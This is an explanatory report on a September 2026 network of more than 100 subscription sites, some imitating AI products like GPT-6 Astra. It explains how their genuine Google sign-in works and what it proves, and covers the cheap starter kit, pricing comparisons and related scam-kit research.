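# The fake AI subscription sites that used a genuine Google sign-in (September 2026)

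## What did the researchers find in September 2026?

On 21 September 2026, the security company Malwarebytes reported on a network of more than 100 websites that sold online subscriptions, many of them for AI tools. Some of the sites used the names of existing products, including GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI had announced less than three weeks earlier. Others used brand names with no public history. Visitors logged in with a Google account on Google's real login page, then saw a page of paid plans. Prices ranged from under $10 a month to more than $2,000 a year.

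Dasic (2026) linked the sites through the files they share and their developers' closely related email addresses. The Japanese edition of the report is titled *安価なツールキットを使って2,000ドルのAIサブスクリプションを販売する偽サイト* (roughly, "Fake sites that use a cheap toolkit to sell $2,000 AI subscriptions"). A day after the report, Markovic (2026) summarised the findings in *Scammers use genuine Google sign-ins to sell costly, unverified AI subscriptions* for Help Net Security, a computer security news site.

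The network has two kinds of site. An *imitation site* uses the name of an existing product that it has no known link to. An *unfamiliar brand* is a site that sells under a name with no public history, so outsiders can hardly check who the seller is or whether the advertised claims are true. Both kinds run on the same *starter kit*, which is ready-made website code with accounts and billing built in. Anyone can buy this kit for $249.

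A careful visitor can check an imitation site more easily than one selling an unfamiliar brand, because the real product has an official website and official prices to compare it with. A few minutes of searching will turn these up.

### What a visitor saw

At first, the sites looked like those of an ordinary software company, with professional design, confident copy and a padlock in the browser. As Dasic points out, the padlock means only that the browser encrypts traffic to and from a site, so it doesn't show who runs the site.

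The pages also displayed performance comparisons, star ratings and exact user counts as signs of popularity. A site called Astra AI, which offered study tools, listed more than 12 million students as users. Another displayed the names of well-known companies as customers, but Dasic found no evidence that those companies were connected to it. Website owners can publish any figures they like, so such figures are worth nothing without outside confirmation. Nobody had confirmed these, and there were no independent reviews or official product listings to check the claims against.

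On the sites that Dasic examined, the controls on the front page did nothing until the visitor logged in. Clicking "Sign in" or "Get started" led to Google's login page, where the site requested the visitor's name, email address and profile picture. After logging in, the visitor landed on a pricing page. The account area had paid plans, usage credits and a payment history, but not the advertised image generator or video editor.

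None of the examined sites let visitors try the product before paying. Several asked users to upload documents, recordings or other files for the tool to process before they had seen it work.

The lack of a trial is weak evidence by itself, as Dasic concedes, because many legitimate services require payment first. The more serious problem is that buyers can't find out whom they are paying. Markovic reports that most of the sites gave no company name or business address, and that the only contact was an email address at the site's own domain.

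### Why this was not ordinary phishing

A story about unknown websites and Google logins sounds like phishing, which means tricking people into handing over passwords, codes or account access. MDN, a reference site for web developers, describes the basic form. An attacker registers a web address that looks almost like a bank's, copies the bank's site there, and emails customers a reason to visit. Anyone who types a password into the copy gives it to the attacker.

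Dasic found nothing of that sort on the sites examined. They had no fake password forms, and they didn't push malware downloads either. Visitors typed their passwords into a page at Google's own address, so the subscription site never received them. (This holds for the sites that Malwarebytes examined, which need not be every one of the 100-odd in the network.)

A month later, in *Fake Amazon Music x YouTube deal lures creators*, the same researcher, Dasic (2026), described a case that does fit the definition. A supposed portal for YouTube creators used a creator's own videos and viewing figures to look convincing, then stole the creator's Google login. That scheme targeted the account itself, whereas the subscription sites used the login as a step towards a price list. Any money their operators made would have come from people who paid for a plan.

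### The names on the sites

Dasic gives five examples of borrowed names:

- **GPT-6 Astra** is OpenAI's AI model, about which more below.
- **DaVinci Resolve** is a video editor.
- **OpenCut** is another video editor.
- **PixAI** generates anime-style pictures.
- **Omegle** was a chat service, and it closed in 2023.

The site using Omegle's name was only loosely an imitation, because the original no longer exists. It offered text and video chats with strangers. A visitor could take it for a revival and would have no current Omegle subscription to compare it with.

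Not all of the services were AI products, although Markovic's headline and the title of Malwarebytes' own report both refer to AI subscriptions. A chat service for strangers is not an AI product, and a video editor may not be one. Not every site copied an existing product, either. VoicesCloning, which advertised that it could reproduce a voice from a ten-second recording, doesn't use the name of any product Dasic mentions. Neither does Astra AI, though its name shares a word with that of OpenAI's model. Dasic's screenshot captions call the GPT-6 Astra, PixAI, DaVinci Resolve and OpenCut sites fake, but don't use the word for VoicesCloning or Astra AI.

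It is unclear how the 100-odd sites divide between the two kinds. Five borrowed names would be a small share, but these are only examples, and the real number may well be higher. Either way, it would be wrong to describe the sites as "more than 100 fake versions of popular AI products".

### The prices, and what GPT-6 Astra really cost

Markovic's opening sentence has subscriptions worth "up to $2,000 a year". Further down, the same article gives the top of the range as more than $2,000, and that matches Dasic's account. The difference sounds pedantic until one looks at the imitation GPT-6 Astra site, which had plans at $89, $169 and $249 a month. Twelve monthly payments come to $1,068, $2,028 and $2,988. So the middle plan already breaks through a $2,000 ceiling, and the top plan overshoots it by nearly half. (These totals are plain multiplication. If the site gave a discount for paying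 yearly, a buyer would have paid less.)

To judge those prices one needs the real ones, and in September 2026 the real ones were confusing.

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The company markets it as its most capable model, for jobs such as coding, research and operating ordinary computer programs on a user's behalf. In its forum announcement, *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, OpenAI promised a release "in phases". Willison (2026) quoted the company's plan the same day in *GPT‑6 Astra*. A limited set of organisations would get the model first, and ChatGPT Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers would follow "over the coming days". Developers would get access through OpenAI's API, which lets other companies connect their own software to a model and pay by use.

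At first, only enterprise customers on OpenAI's cybersecurity platform had GPT-6 Astra, while many people with paid plans waited, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout*. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for the rollout. On 4 September, Hall (2026) reported in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* that the model was reaching Business customers and Pro customers on the $100 and $200 plans. Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra is on ChatGPT Plus, but only in Work and Codex* also dates the first access for Plus subscribers to that day. OpenAI gave subscribers extra usage to compensate for the delay and warned them that buying credits would not get them access sooner.

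What a subscriber then got depended on the plan. Plus, at $20 a month, included limited use of Astra, and Jordan News' *Astra Arrives on ChatGPT Plus* noted that this required no additional subscription. Plus users could reach the model only in Work, an agent for longer jobs, and in Codex, the tool for software development. In the ordinary chat window the model was called GPT-6 Pro, which OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* listed only for the Pro, Business and Enterprise plans. The launch of Astra did not raise the personal plan prices of $20, $100 and $200, which Business Today's *OpenAI introduces new ChatGPT Pro Plan* had reported in April.

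| Plan | Per month | Twelve monthly payments | Access to GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation site, lowest plan | $89 | $1,068 | Unknown |
| Imitation site, middle plan | $169 | $2,028 | Unknown |
| Imitation site, top plan | $249 | $2,988 | Unknown |
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | $240 | Limited use, in Work and Codex |
| ChatGPT Pro, lower tier | $100 | $1,200 | Also in chat, 50 messages a week |
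| ChatGPT Pro, higher tier | $200 | $2,400 | Also in chat, 200 messages a week |

A buyer who knew OpenAI's prices fairly well could have seen nothing odd in the imitation site's. Its cheapest plan, at $89 a month, cost more than four times as much as OpenAI's Plus plan, the cheapest genuine route to the model, but Plus had tight limits. In *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex*, a help page as it stood in December 2026, OpenAI estimates that Plus users get 5 to 45 Astra messages in five hours. Using Astra in the ordinary chat window cost $100 a month, slightly more than the imitation site's cheapest plan. The site's $169 plan was also cheaper than OpenAI's higher Pro tier. Only its top plan cost more than both Pro tiers sold in September, and by December OpenAI was selling a Pro plan at $500.

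The better clue was that the imitation site sold a monthly subscription to "GPT-6 Astra" as a separate product. OpenAI had announced no such subscription. It included Astra in its ChatGPT plans and charged developers by use.

The timing also suggests how some visitors may have reached the imitation site. Malwarebytes' report came 18 days after OpenAI's announcement. Unless the seller knew the name in advance, the site went up, or took on the Astra name, within that span. During the same period, some people who were already paying OpenAI opened ChatGPT and could not find the model they had read about. They may have searched for the name and ended up on the wrong site. This is a guess, because Dasic's description of the sites starts after the visitor has arrived and doesn't cover whether people came from search results, advertisements or elsewhere.

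### What the findings leave open

The size of the harm is also unclear, because neither Dasic's account of the sites and their prices nor Markovic's summary gives the number of buyers or the amount of money taken. "More than 100" is the number of websites, whether or not anyone bought a plan from them. The user figures on the sites can't be used to estimate the harm, for the reasons above.

Neither account describes a researcher paying for a plan to see what came next, and this gap matters most for deciding what the sites are. A buyer of the $89 plan may have received nothing, a cheaper model under Astra's name, or access to the real Astra that the seller had bought and resold at a markup. The last would have been feasible. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* lists API prices from $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (a token is a fragment of text, often shorter than a word),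 so $89 would cover nearly 1.8 million output tokens, ignoring input. Many customers would use less than that in a month, and the seller could keep the difference.

The pricing page would look the same in each of these cases. Markovic's headline calls the sellers scammers. The borrowed names and unsupported customer lists give that word some support, because they could mislead a buyer about who was selling, regardless of what the buyer received afterwards. The evidence visible before payment can't show whether the sellers also took money and provided nothing in return.

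The two reports also include no reply from the people behind the sites, Google, OpenAI, or the other companies whose names the sites used. Google's reply would be the most useful because each login passed through its servers, so it should be able to count the accounts that signed in. That count would at least put an upper limit on how many people reached a pricing page that way.

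## What does a genuine Google sign-in prove about a site?

A genuine Google sign-in proves almost nothing about the site that uses it. It proves that the visitor controls a Google account, and it keeps the visitor's password away from the site. Markovic opens by claiming that the real login screen is what makes these sites convincing, which is plausible, although the article offers no evidence from buyers.

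### How the login works

Google sign-in uses two standards. *OAuth* lets a user share chosen data or access from one service with another without handing over a password, as when a scheduling app reads someone's Google Calendar. OAuth handles only permissions, so *OpenID Connect* adds logging in. The OpenID Foundation's specification, *OpenID Connect Core 1.0*, describes it as "a simple identity layer on top of the OAuth 2.0 protocol". A site can use it to verify who a user is and to get some basic profile details.

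Google's developer guide *OpenID Connect* sets out the sign-in steps for a site that has its own server. Suppose a study site called Brightpage wants to let a visitor called Ana Lind log in (both are invented).

1. Brightpage's owner creates a project in Google's developer console. Google issues a client ID, which is a public identifier for the site, and a client secret, which works like a password for it. The owner also registers a return address, where Google will send people after they log in.
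2. Ana clicks "Sign in with Google". Brightpage sends her browser to Google with the client ID, the return address and a list of scopes. A *scope* is a single permission, such as seeing the user's email address.
3. Ana types her password into Google's page. Google then shows her the *consent screen*, which names the application asking for data and lists what it asks for. She agrees.
4. Google sends her browser back to the return address with a one-time code.
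5. Brightpage's server sends the code and the client secret directly to Google. In exchange it gets an ID token, which is a short record about Ana with Google's digital signature on it.
6. Brightpage looks Ana up in its own list of users and opens an account for her if she is new.

The code in step 4 passes through Ana's browser, where other software might see it. A thief could do little with the code alone, because Google also requires the client secret before it releases the token.

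The request in step 2 would contain values like these, leaving off the "https" at the start of the return address:

```
client_id      111122223333.apps.googleusercontent.com
response_type  code
scope          openid email profile
redirect_uri   brightpage.example/after-login
state          k7Qz04vXw2mB
nonce          5503-9127-0046
```

The three scopes cover the login itself, Ana's email address, and her name and picture. The `state` value is a random string that Brightpage keeps and compares when Ana returns, so that an attacker can't insert a forged reply into her visit. The `nonce` is another random value, which reappears in the token and prevents anyone from reusing an old token. Google refuses the request if the return address differs at all from the one the owner registered.

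The token that Brightpage gets in step 5 would contain something like this:

```
{
  "iss": "accounts.google.com",
  "aud": "111122223333.apps.googleusercontent.com",
  "sub": "100000000000000000042",
  "email": "ana.lind@example.com",
  "email_verified": true,
  "name": "Ana Lind",
  "picture": "(address of her profile picture)",
  "iat": 1789473600,
  "exp": 1789477200,
  "nonce": "5503-9127-0046"
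}
```

`iss` is the issuer, Google, and `aud` is the site the token is meant for. The long number after `sub` identifies Ana's Google account. It never changes, and Google never assigns it to another account. An email address can change, so Google tells developers to recognise returning users by `sub`. `iat` and `exp` are the times of issue and expiry, an hour apart, in seconds since the start of 1970.

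The token doesn't contain Ana's password. Its only information about Brightpage is the client ID, which Google issued before the site had any users.

### What each step proves

| Step | What it proves | Who learns this |
|---|---|---|
| The owner registers the site | Someone with a Google account set up a project | Google |
| Ana logs in on Google's page | Her password went only to Google | Ana, if she checks the page's address |
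| Google returns the code | The reply went to an address that the owner had registered | Google |
| The server exchanges the code | The server has the client secret | Google |
| The site reads the token | The visitor controls this Google account | The site |

Almost all of this proof is for Google and the site. Ana learns only that her password went to Google and nowhere else. The sign-in tells her nothing about the site, just as showing a passport at a hotel desk identifies a guest to the clerk but tells the guest nothing about the hotel.

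During the sign-in, Google does not establish who runs Brightpage, whether a study tool exists behind the login page, or whether a paid plan would give access to it. Payment comes later and is not part of the sign-in.

Even the point about the password holds only if the page is really Google's, and criminals do make copies. *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude imitated in fake ads that steal credentials* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a campaign that took both passwords and the extra codes that people enter after them. The fake portal for YouTube creators that Dasic described in October was also meant to steal the login itself. Google requires developers to let users always check the address of the login page, but a criminal with a copied page has no reason to comply.

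### What an application can ask for

The subscription sites that Dasic examined didn't ask for access to Gmail or Google Drive. This limited what the sites could do with a visitor's Google account, but it also put them in the category that Google reviews least.

Google sorts scopes into three classes and, according to its *OAuth App Verification Help Center*, requires review only for the sensitive and restricted ones. Google's *Sensitive scope verification* and *Verification requirements* give the details, and *Google security review*, a guide from the software vendor Nango, has examples of restricted scopes.

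| Class | Examples | What Google requires |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensitive | Name, email address, profile picture | No review of the data request, but a brand check before the application's name or logo can appear |
| Sensitive | Reading calendar events, adding a contact, deleting a YouTube video | The brand check, a written justification, a demonstration video and a review of up to 10 days |
| Restricted | Reading Gmail, most kinds of access to Google Drive | The same evidence, plus a yearly security assessment by an approved outside firm |

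When an application requests sensitive or restricted data without approval, Google warns users that it hasn't verified the application. Google also limits the application to 100 new users, according to its *Manage App Audience* page. The limit covers the whole life of the project, and the owner can't reset it.

The demonstration video has to show an application's features working with the data it requests. The subscription sites had only a price list behind the login, so it isn't obvious what their operators could have filmed. They never had to show Google a working product because they asked only for names, email addresses and pictures.

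A short list of requests isn't suspicious in itself, because Google tells every developer to ask for as little as possible. An honest study site would send the same request as Brightpage. The short list means the sign-in doesn't give the site access to the visitor's mailbox, but it doesn't show whether the seller is honest.

Scopes also cover only the data that Google holds. If someone uploads a contract to one of the sites, the file goes straight to the seller and Google's review doesn't cover it, even if that person refused the site access to Google Drive.

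### Consent phishing, and the "Google Docs" case of 2017

In *consent phishing*, an attacker gets people to approve a harmful application on a real consent screen. The attacker registers an application with Google, has it request valuable access, such as permission to read email, and sends people a link. The victim logs in on Google's page, so the attacker never sees the password. The attacker doesn't need it, because once the victim agrees, Google gives the application an access token, which lets it access whatever the victim approved. The application can also ask for a refresh token, which keeps that access going after the victim leaves.

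People often have good reasons to approve such requests. Denniss and Mahendran (2016) of Google wrote in *Setting expectations for accessing user data via OAuth* that users often want to share data with applications to personalise or improve them. A mail organiser, for instance, needs to read mail to work.

Eight months after that post, on 3 May 2017, many people received emails that appeared to come from someone they knew and invited them to open a shared document. The link led to Google's real login and consent pages, where an application called "Google Docs", unrelated to the real Google Docs, asked for permission to read, send, delete and manage their email, and to manage their contacts. When someone agreed, the application sent the same invitation to that person's contacts, so it spread quickly. Google shut it down within about an hour and said that it had affected fewer than 0.1% of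 Gmail users. Gmail had more than a billion users at the time, so that could still mean about a million people.

Afterwards, in 2017, Google tightened its review of new web applications that ask for user data and introduced the warning screen for unverified ones. From 2019 it also required outside security assessments for many applications that read Gmail.

The same trick would be much harder under the current rules. Google's guidance bans application names that could pass for its own products, such as "Gmail for Android". An unverified application that asked to read email would trigger the warning and be limited to 100 new users, too few for a worm to spread far.

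None of this would have hindered the imitation GPT-6 Astra site. It didn't ask for access to users' email or files, so neither the warning nor the limit applied, and the name it used wasn't Google's. Google bases its scrutiny on what an application could take from a Google account, and a seller doesn't need anything from that account to charge $89 to someone's bank card.

### What brand verification checks

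For a site that asks only for basic details, the main hurdle is *brand verification*. This is Google's check of an application's name, logo, domain and privacy policy before the name and logo appear on the consent screen. Google's *Submit for brand verification* and Google's *Manage OAuth App Branding* list what the owner needs:

- proof of control over the site's domain, through a Google tool for website owners
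- a public home page on that domain that describes what the application does and isn't just a login form
- a privacy policy on the same domain, explaining how the site uses data from Google
- a name that people couldn't confuse with the brands of Google or other organisations

These lists don't mention a company registration, a street address or a trademark certificate. An impostor could honestly meet all the requirements except the rule about names, because the owner of an imitation site controls its domain and can publish a home page and a privacy policy there.

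The check is also quick. The owner clicks a button, and Google says the automated evaluation "usually completes in a few minutes". If it can't reach a result, a manual review usually takes another two or three business days.

Google can also act later. Its *OAuth 2.0 Policies* allow it to suspend or revoke access, including to other Google services, for applications that misrepresent their identity or try to deceive users. An application named "GPT-6 Astra" with no link to OpenAI would seem to clearly qualify. It is unclear whether Google has used this power against any of the sites. Suspending one site's project also might not affect the others, because each project has its own consent screen and an operator who wanted a different name on each site would presumably need a separate project for each.

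Google's pages differ on whether the brand check is compulsory. Its policies require applications open to the public to have verified brand information. According to the help centre, the check is optional for an application that asks only for non-sensitive data, unless the owner wants its name or logo on the consent screen. If the help centre describes what happens in practice, a site can offer Google sign-in to anyone without passing a brand check, but the consent screen will show a domain instead of the application's name.

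### How "GPT-6 Astra" could have reached the consent screen

One of Dasic's screenshots shows a consent screen on which, according to the caption, "GPT-6 Astra" requests the visitor's details. What follows is inferred from Google's published rules, and Google hasn't confirmed it.

The simplest explanation is that someone submitted the name "GPT-6 Astra" for brand verification and Google's check passed it. According to Google, users see only an application's domain until its name has been verified. An applicant could not get around this by passing the check as "Photo Browser" and then changing the name, because users don't see a new name until it has passed too. The 18 days between OpenAI's announcement and Malwarebytes' report were enough time for both the automated check and a manual review.

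If this is what happened, the check let through a name that Google's rule forbids. The model was new, but that is a poor excuse because OpenAI had used "GPT" in its product names for years.

Google's *App Identity & Branding*, a list of common reasons for refusal, suggests how a false name might get through. One reason is a mismatch between the names on the home page and the consent screen, which an imitation site can avoid by using the same false name on both. Another is a name that doesn't "uniquely identify" the brand, but the advice for fixing this is to remove Google's product names and trademarks, and it doesn't mention anyone else's. This is weak evidence, because the page is general guidance and doesn't describe the software, but it is consistent with a check that catches fake Google products more reliably than fake OpenAI ones.

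The mismatch test may also reject legitimate applications, according to *OAuth branding verification stuck*, a complaint on Google's developer forum. The developer of an application called LearnStack used an outside company to handle logins, and because LearnStack was unverified, the consent screen showed that company's domain. The automated check rejected the application at once, apparently because the domain didn't match the name on LearnStack's home page. This is the developer's own diagnosis, and Google may see the matter differently. If it is right, a developer using a real name can fail a test that an impostor would pass by using a matching name and domain.

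The screenshot has at least two other possible explanations. One is that the application may never have left Google's "Testing" setting, which is meant for unfinished software. Such applications normally admit only 100 listed testers, who see a warning and have to approve the application again after seven days. But if an application requests only a name, email address and profile, anyone can log in, with no warning or expiry date. Google also asks for brand verification only from applications that have left this setting. If the consent screen shows unchecked names during testing, the operator could have typed in "GPT-6 Astra" and skipped the check. However, Google says that names appear only after verification and mentions no exception for testing, so this explanation is less certain.

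The caption may also be imprecise. If the site's domain contained the words "GPT-6 Astra", an unverified application would have shown that domain, and whoever wrote the caption could reasonably have shortened it to the product's name. In that case, Google's brand check would not have been involved.

The first explanation seems most likely, because it doesn't require a gap in Google's documentation or loose wording in the caption. Which explanation is right makes little difference to a visitor, since none of them involves Google asking OpenAI whether the application was genuine. The LearnStack case is also a reason not to read too much into a bare domain, because an ordinary developer can end up with one.

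### The contact address on the consent screen

Users can also click the application's name on the consent screen to see an email address, which Markovic calls the developer contact. Markovic reports that several of the sites used free webmail addresses unconnected to the brand on the page.

Google keeps two email addresses for each project, a user support email that visitors see and a developer contact that receives Google's notices. The webmail addresses that Malwarebytes saw were therefore presumably support addresses, even if the article calls them something else.

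Developers must choose the support address from a menu, which lists the address they are logged in with and those of any Google Groups (shared mailing lists) they manage. For someone logged in to a personal Gmail account, the menu includes that Gmail address. Showing a company address takes an extra step, such as logging in with a company account or registering the company address with Google. Many honest people with small projects probably skip this step.

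This is why free webmail is only a weak warning sign. Malwarebytes makes the same concession in the passage that Markovic quotes, and adds that such an address should raise questions when a service claims millions of users or presents itself as an established company. How much it should count depends on what the site claims to be. A Gmail address is perfectly normal for a student's weekend project. It would be odd for Astra AI, with its supposed 12 million students, and very odd for a product that was supposed to come from OpenAI. (It is unclear which of the sites had the webmail addresses.)

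An address at the site's own domain isn't much better, because whoever owns a domain can create any address there. An address at a domain that already belongs to the company in question would mean more. An outsider would have to log in to Google with one of OpenAI's addresses, or manage a Google Group that uses it, to put it on the screen, and neither should be easy. But the address appears only if the visitor clicks the application's name, so someone who goes straight to "Continue" won't see it.

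## How can a $249 kit produce more than 100 sites?

The buyer pays for the kit once and can reuse its code for every site, if the licence allows it. Each new site needs only its own name, design, product description and web address. On rough assumptions, 100 sites would cost about $1,650, or $16.50 each.

### What the kit supplies and what the buyer adds

Dasic doesn't name the kit but describes it as a legitimate product for launching online services quickly. It costs a one-time $249, and additional templates cost about $2 each. Its seller advertises that customers can launch a product within an hour.

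Such kits exist because online subscription businesses need much the same software, whatever they sell. Customers must be able to open accounts, pay, change plans and cancel. The owner needs a page for looking up customers and solving their problems. This software can take a programmer weeks to write, and it does little to make one product better than another. A developer who has written it once can therefore sell copies to others.

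Take Brightpage, the invented study site from the previous section, and suppose its owner is an honest programmer who wants to turn lecture notes into quizzes. The work would divide roughly as follows. (The accounts, billing, file storage and admin tools come from Dasic's description. The finer details are typical of starter kits and may differ in this one.)

| Part of the site | What the kit supplies | What Brightpage's owner adds |
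|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Registration, login and account settings | A Google project in Brightpage's name |
| Billing | Pricing page, checkout and payment history | Plans, prices and an account with a payment company |
| File storage | A way to upload and keep files | Limits on what students can upload |
| Admin tools | Pages for managing customers | Someone to answer them |
| Public pages | Templates filled with sample text | Name, logo, product description and domain |
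| The product | Nothing | The quiz generator |

An honest owner would probably spend most of their time on the work in the last row. The advertised hour can hardly include that work unless the product already exists.

A buyer of the kit who filled in every row except the last would have a login that led only to a price list, as on the sites that Dasic examined. But a seller who kept a working product behind the payment page would have the same kind of login.

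The shared code also explains why sites with different colours, fonts and product names had identical checkout pages and account settings. It is weaker evidence of who owns the sites, because unrelated buyers of the kit would get the same files.

### What 100 sites would cost

The sum below uses the kit and template prices that Dasic gives. It assumes that a domain costs $12 a year and that each site uses one new template.

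- Kit: $249
- 100 templates at $2: $200
- 100 domains at $12: $1,200
- Total: $1,649

Nearly three-quarters of the total is the assumed price of the domains. Once the operator has the kit, each further site costs only $14.

Seven customers each paying for one month of the imitation GPT-6 Astra site's $249 plan would bring in $1,743, enough to cover the cost of the whole network before fees. At $89 a month, it would take 19 customers. The network could therefore cover its cost even if most of its sites sold nothing.

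At $14 a site, an operator can afford to try many names and see which attract buyers. This may be why the network used names as minor as OpenCut as well as the name of OpenAI's newest model. In the University of Virginia's *AI makes it easier to code websites including ones that scam consumers*, Zach Edwards, an analyst at the security company Silent Push, says impostors are now targeting smaller brands. The article is about sites built with AI, but a cheap kit should have the same effect.

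The sum leaves out several costs, and some of them could be larger than the total.

**Payment fees.** At an assumed 5%, the seven sales would leave $1,656, which only just covers the bill.

**Hosting** is the monthly rent for the computers that serve the pages. At an assumed $5 a site, 100 sites would add $500 a month, although small sites can share a server for less.

**Running a model** costs money only if paying customers get to use one, so the cost could be zero or a large part of the subscription price.

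A cheap site can still lose money if its operators pay for advertising. Suppose, as an invented example, that each visitor costs $1 in search advertisements and one visitor in 100 subscribes. Each sale then costs $100, so in the first month a $249 plan leaves $149 and an $89 plan loses $11. The operators may not have advertised at all.

If each site took the advertised hour, 100 sites would take 100 hours of labour. Dasic expects later versions to take less time than the first.

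**Licence limits.** Some software sellers charge for each site that uses their code. If this one did, and the operator obeyed, the cost would be about 16 times higher. (An operator who borrows OpenAI's name may not be careful about licence terms.)

| Assumptions | Total | Per site | One-month sales at $249 needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One licence, $12 domains | $1,649 | $16.49 | 7 |
| One licence, $30 domains | $3,449 | $34.49 | 14 |
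| One licence per site, $12 domains | $26,300 | $263 | 106 |

Even in the last case, the network needs only about one sale per site. So the low cost makes a network of this size plausible, but it doesn't show that this one made a profit.

### The demo material left on the sites

A starter kit usually looks like the finished website of an imaginary company, so the buyer can see where everything goes. The buyer is supposed to replace the sample text, but some sites in the network still contained some of it.

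Dasic found the kit's brand name, promotional banners and generic menu items on the sites, along with testimonials from people and companies that plainly had nothing to do with the service on sale. One site presented the kit's demo list of companies as its own customers. On another, the name of a paid plan still included "boilerplate", a programmers' term for reusable starter code.

An honest developer in a hurry could easily overlook a menu item. The testimonials and the customer list are more serious, because visitors may rely on them when deciding whether to pay. One site falsely named well-known companies as customers. Those names may have come from the same demo list rather than from the operator, although Dasic doesn't say so.

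The "boilerplate" plan appeared on the pricing page, one of the most visible places on the site. An operator with many paying customers would probably have noticed the mistake or heard about it from one of them. The mistake is therefore slight evidence that the site had few customers or that its operator gave it little attention.

### AI website builders

An AI website builder generates a site from a written description or a screenshot. In *VibeScams*, Rubín, Kramár and Zíka (2025) of Gen, the company behind Norton security software, investigated 40 of these builders. They contacted 12 directly because they had found so many malicious sites there.

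Between January and August 2025, Gen blocked about 140,000 sites that it classed as AI-generated and malicious, or roughly 580 new ones a day. Nearly half were phishing pages that imitated logins for companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, and about a quarter concerned cryptocurrency. If Gen counted any subscription sites like those in the September 2026 network, they would fall into the remainder.

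Gen also says it protected nearly 190,000 users from these sites. That is fewer than one and a half users per site, so the average site reached very few of Gen's customers before it was blocked or abandoned. Scammers who can replace a site for almost nothing may not mind losing one that quickly.

The count could be too high or too low. *VibeScams* doesn't explain how the researchers established that AI had made each site. Their examples include addresses at Webflow and Squarespace, where people can also build sites by hand, so some of the 140,000 may have been built that way. The count also presumably misses some sites, because Gen could block only those its customers tried to visit.

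Netcraft, another security company, had a similar figure at about the same time. According to PYMNTS's *Scammers Employ AI to Build Fake Versions of Real Websites*, it had identified close to 100,000 domains created with illicit AI tools, imitating 194 brands in 68 countries. Netcraft estimated that these made up 6% to 7% of all phishing activity in August 2025.

Two newer figures don't show whether AI-made scam sites have become more common since 2025. Gen reports blocking 114.2 million attacks from fake online shops from January to June 2026, but a single site can account for thousands of attacks. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) describes a network that earned money from advertising banners and spent less than $2.25 to generate each article page.

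All of these counts come from companies that sell protection against scams or advertising fraud. *VibeScams* ends by recommending Norton 360. These companies see far more scam sites than most people do, so their figures are useful, but they also benefit when the threat looks large.

For an operator choosing between a builder and a starter kit, the price would hardly matter. Rubín and colleagues found builders that cost from $0.50 to $500 a month, many with free versions, and some that offered lifetime access for $249 or $599. (The first of those happens to be the price of the starter kit. Nothing else connects the two.)

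The bigger difference is that the starter kit already had accounts and billing, whereas the researchers produced only designs. They used free versions to imitate TikTok and two cryptocurrency exchanges, Coinbase and Binance. They had AI write the instructions too, and in most cases they needed no further changes. A working scam site would have needed a paid plan or more code.

Criminals can easily fill that gap with an AI website builder. Malwarebytes' *Criminals are using AI website builders to clone major brands* (2026) describes a copy of the company's own website that took payments through PayPal and hid the merchant's name from the buyer. A tag in the page's code pointed to v0, Vercel's AI website builder.

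### Kits made for crime

Criminals also sell kits to one another. The best-documented recent example is BlueKit, a phishing service that first appeared on a crime forum in April 2026. Its customers manage their fake login pages from a single dashboard and need little technical knowledge. By September it offered imitations of 97 brands in 176 variants, according to Malwarebytes' *AI-powered phishkit arms criminals with account-hijacking tools in 10 minutes* (2026).

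BlueKit has an AI assistant, but the sites seem to come mostly from its ready-made templates. When the security company Varonis tried the assistant in the spring, it got a rough draft full of placeholders (*Meet Bluekit*, 2026). The assistant may have improved since.

These services can cost more than the starter kit. EvilTokens, a competitor of BlueKit, charged between $600 and $1,500, according to SC Media's *EvilTokens phishing service scales attacks 1,380% with AI integration* (2026). Such services can also produce more sites. *Outsider Phishing Kit Survives Takedown With 700 New Pages* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a kit that generated 700 new pages after Google led an effort to disrupt it.

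BlueKit would have been the wrong tool for the September network, because it steals logins and the subscription sites sold plans. Dishonest buyers of the starter kit also benefit from the fact that honest businesses use it. A security program can block any page that contains BlueKit's code, but blocking every page that contains the starter kit's code would also block legitimate companies.

### Did the network need AI?

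Dasic attributes the sites to a conventional kit and suggests that the network may have grown so large because the kit is easy to reuse. The leftovers are the kit's own demo material, which also suggests that the sites came from a kit.

Another recent case left different traces of AI. *Scammers leave AI fingerprints all over fake antivirus renewal page* (Markovic, 2026) describes a fake Avast page aimed at people in Belgium. Its code included two polite notes in French, telling whoever had ordered the page that the form didn't send data anywhere yet. Malwarebytes thought the notes sounded like an AI assistant handing over its work, but said it couldn't prove this from the files because generated code carries no watermark.

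The subscription sites' operators may well have used AI to write 100 product descriptions or adjust 100 designs, but the finished pages wouldn't necessarily show it. AI would have saved them some time, but people were producing scam sites in bulk before the current AI builders existed. In 2021, Microsoft described BulletProofLink, a criminal service that sold more than 100 phishing templates relatively cheaply. Reusing one good design also still works. SecurityBrief UK reports that Gen traced more than 10.1 million blocked attacks to a single fake-shop template.

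AI could have made more difference to the product, which the kit leaves out. In *Someone Vibe Coded a Free Knockoff of Adobe Creative Suite*, Pearl (2026) reports that Brandon Thomas used Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model from Anthropic, to recreate seven Adobe programs, including the video editor Premiere, and gave them away. The programs were rough but partly worked. This was in October, a few weeks after Malwarebytes' report. If the imitation DaVinci Resolve site had no video editor behind its price list, the difficulty of making a basic one probably wasn't the reason.

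## Is one operator behind the sites?

One operator or a small group may well be behind the sites, but almost all the evidence for this comes from the developers' email addresses. Dasic sees those addresses and the shared files as a sign that "a single operator, or closely connected group, is behind the network", in the English wording that Markovic quotes.

How far a discovery about one site applies to the others depends on whether they share an owner. If one seller owns them all, the false customer list on one site is a reason to distrust the other hundred, but if a hundred strangers bought the same kit, it is a reason to distrust only the seller who published it.

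### The shared files

Every buyer of the kit gets the same code, so identical files on 100 sites are as consistent with 100 separate owners as with one.

The shared files would be much stronger evidence of a single operator if they contained something that doesn't come with the kit, such as the same misspelling in every privacy policy or the same home-made script. Anyone could check this by buying the kit for $249 and comparing its files with those on the sites. Dasic doesn't mention any such additions when describing the kit and the shared files, so it is safest to assume that the identical files came with the kit.

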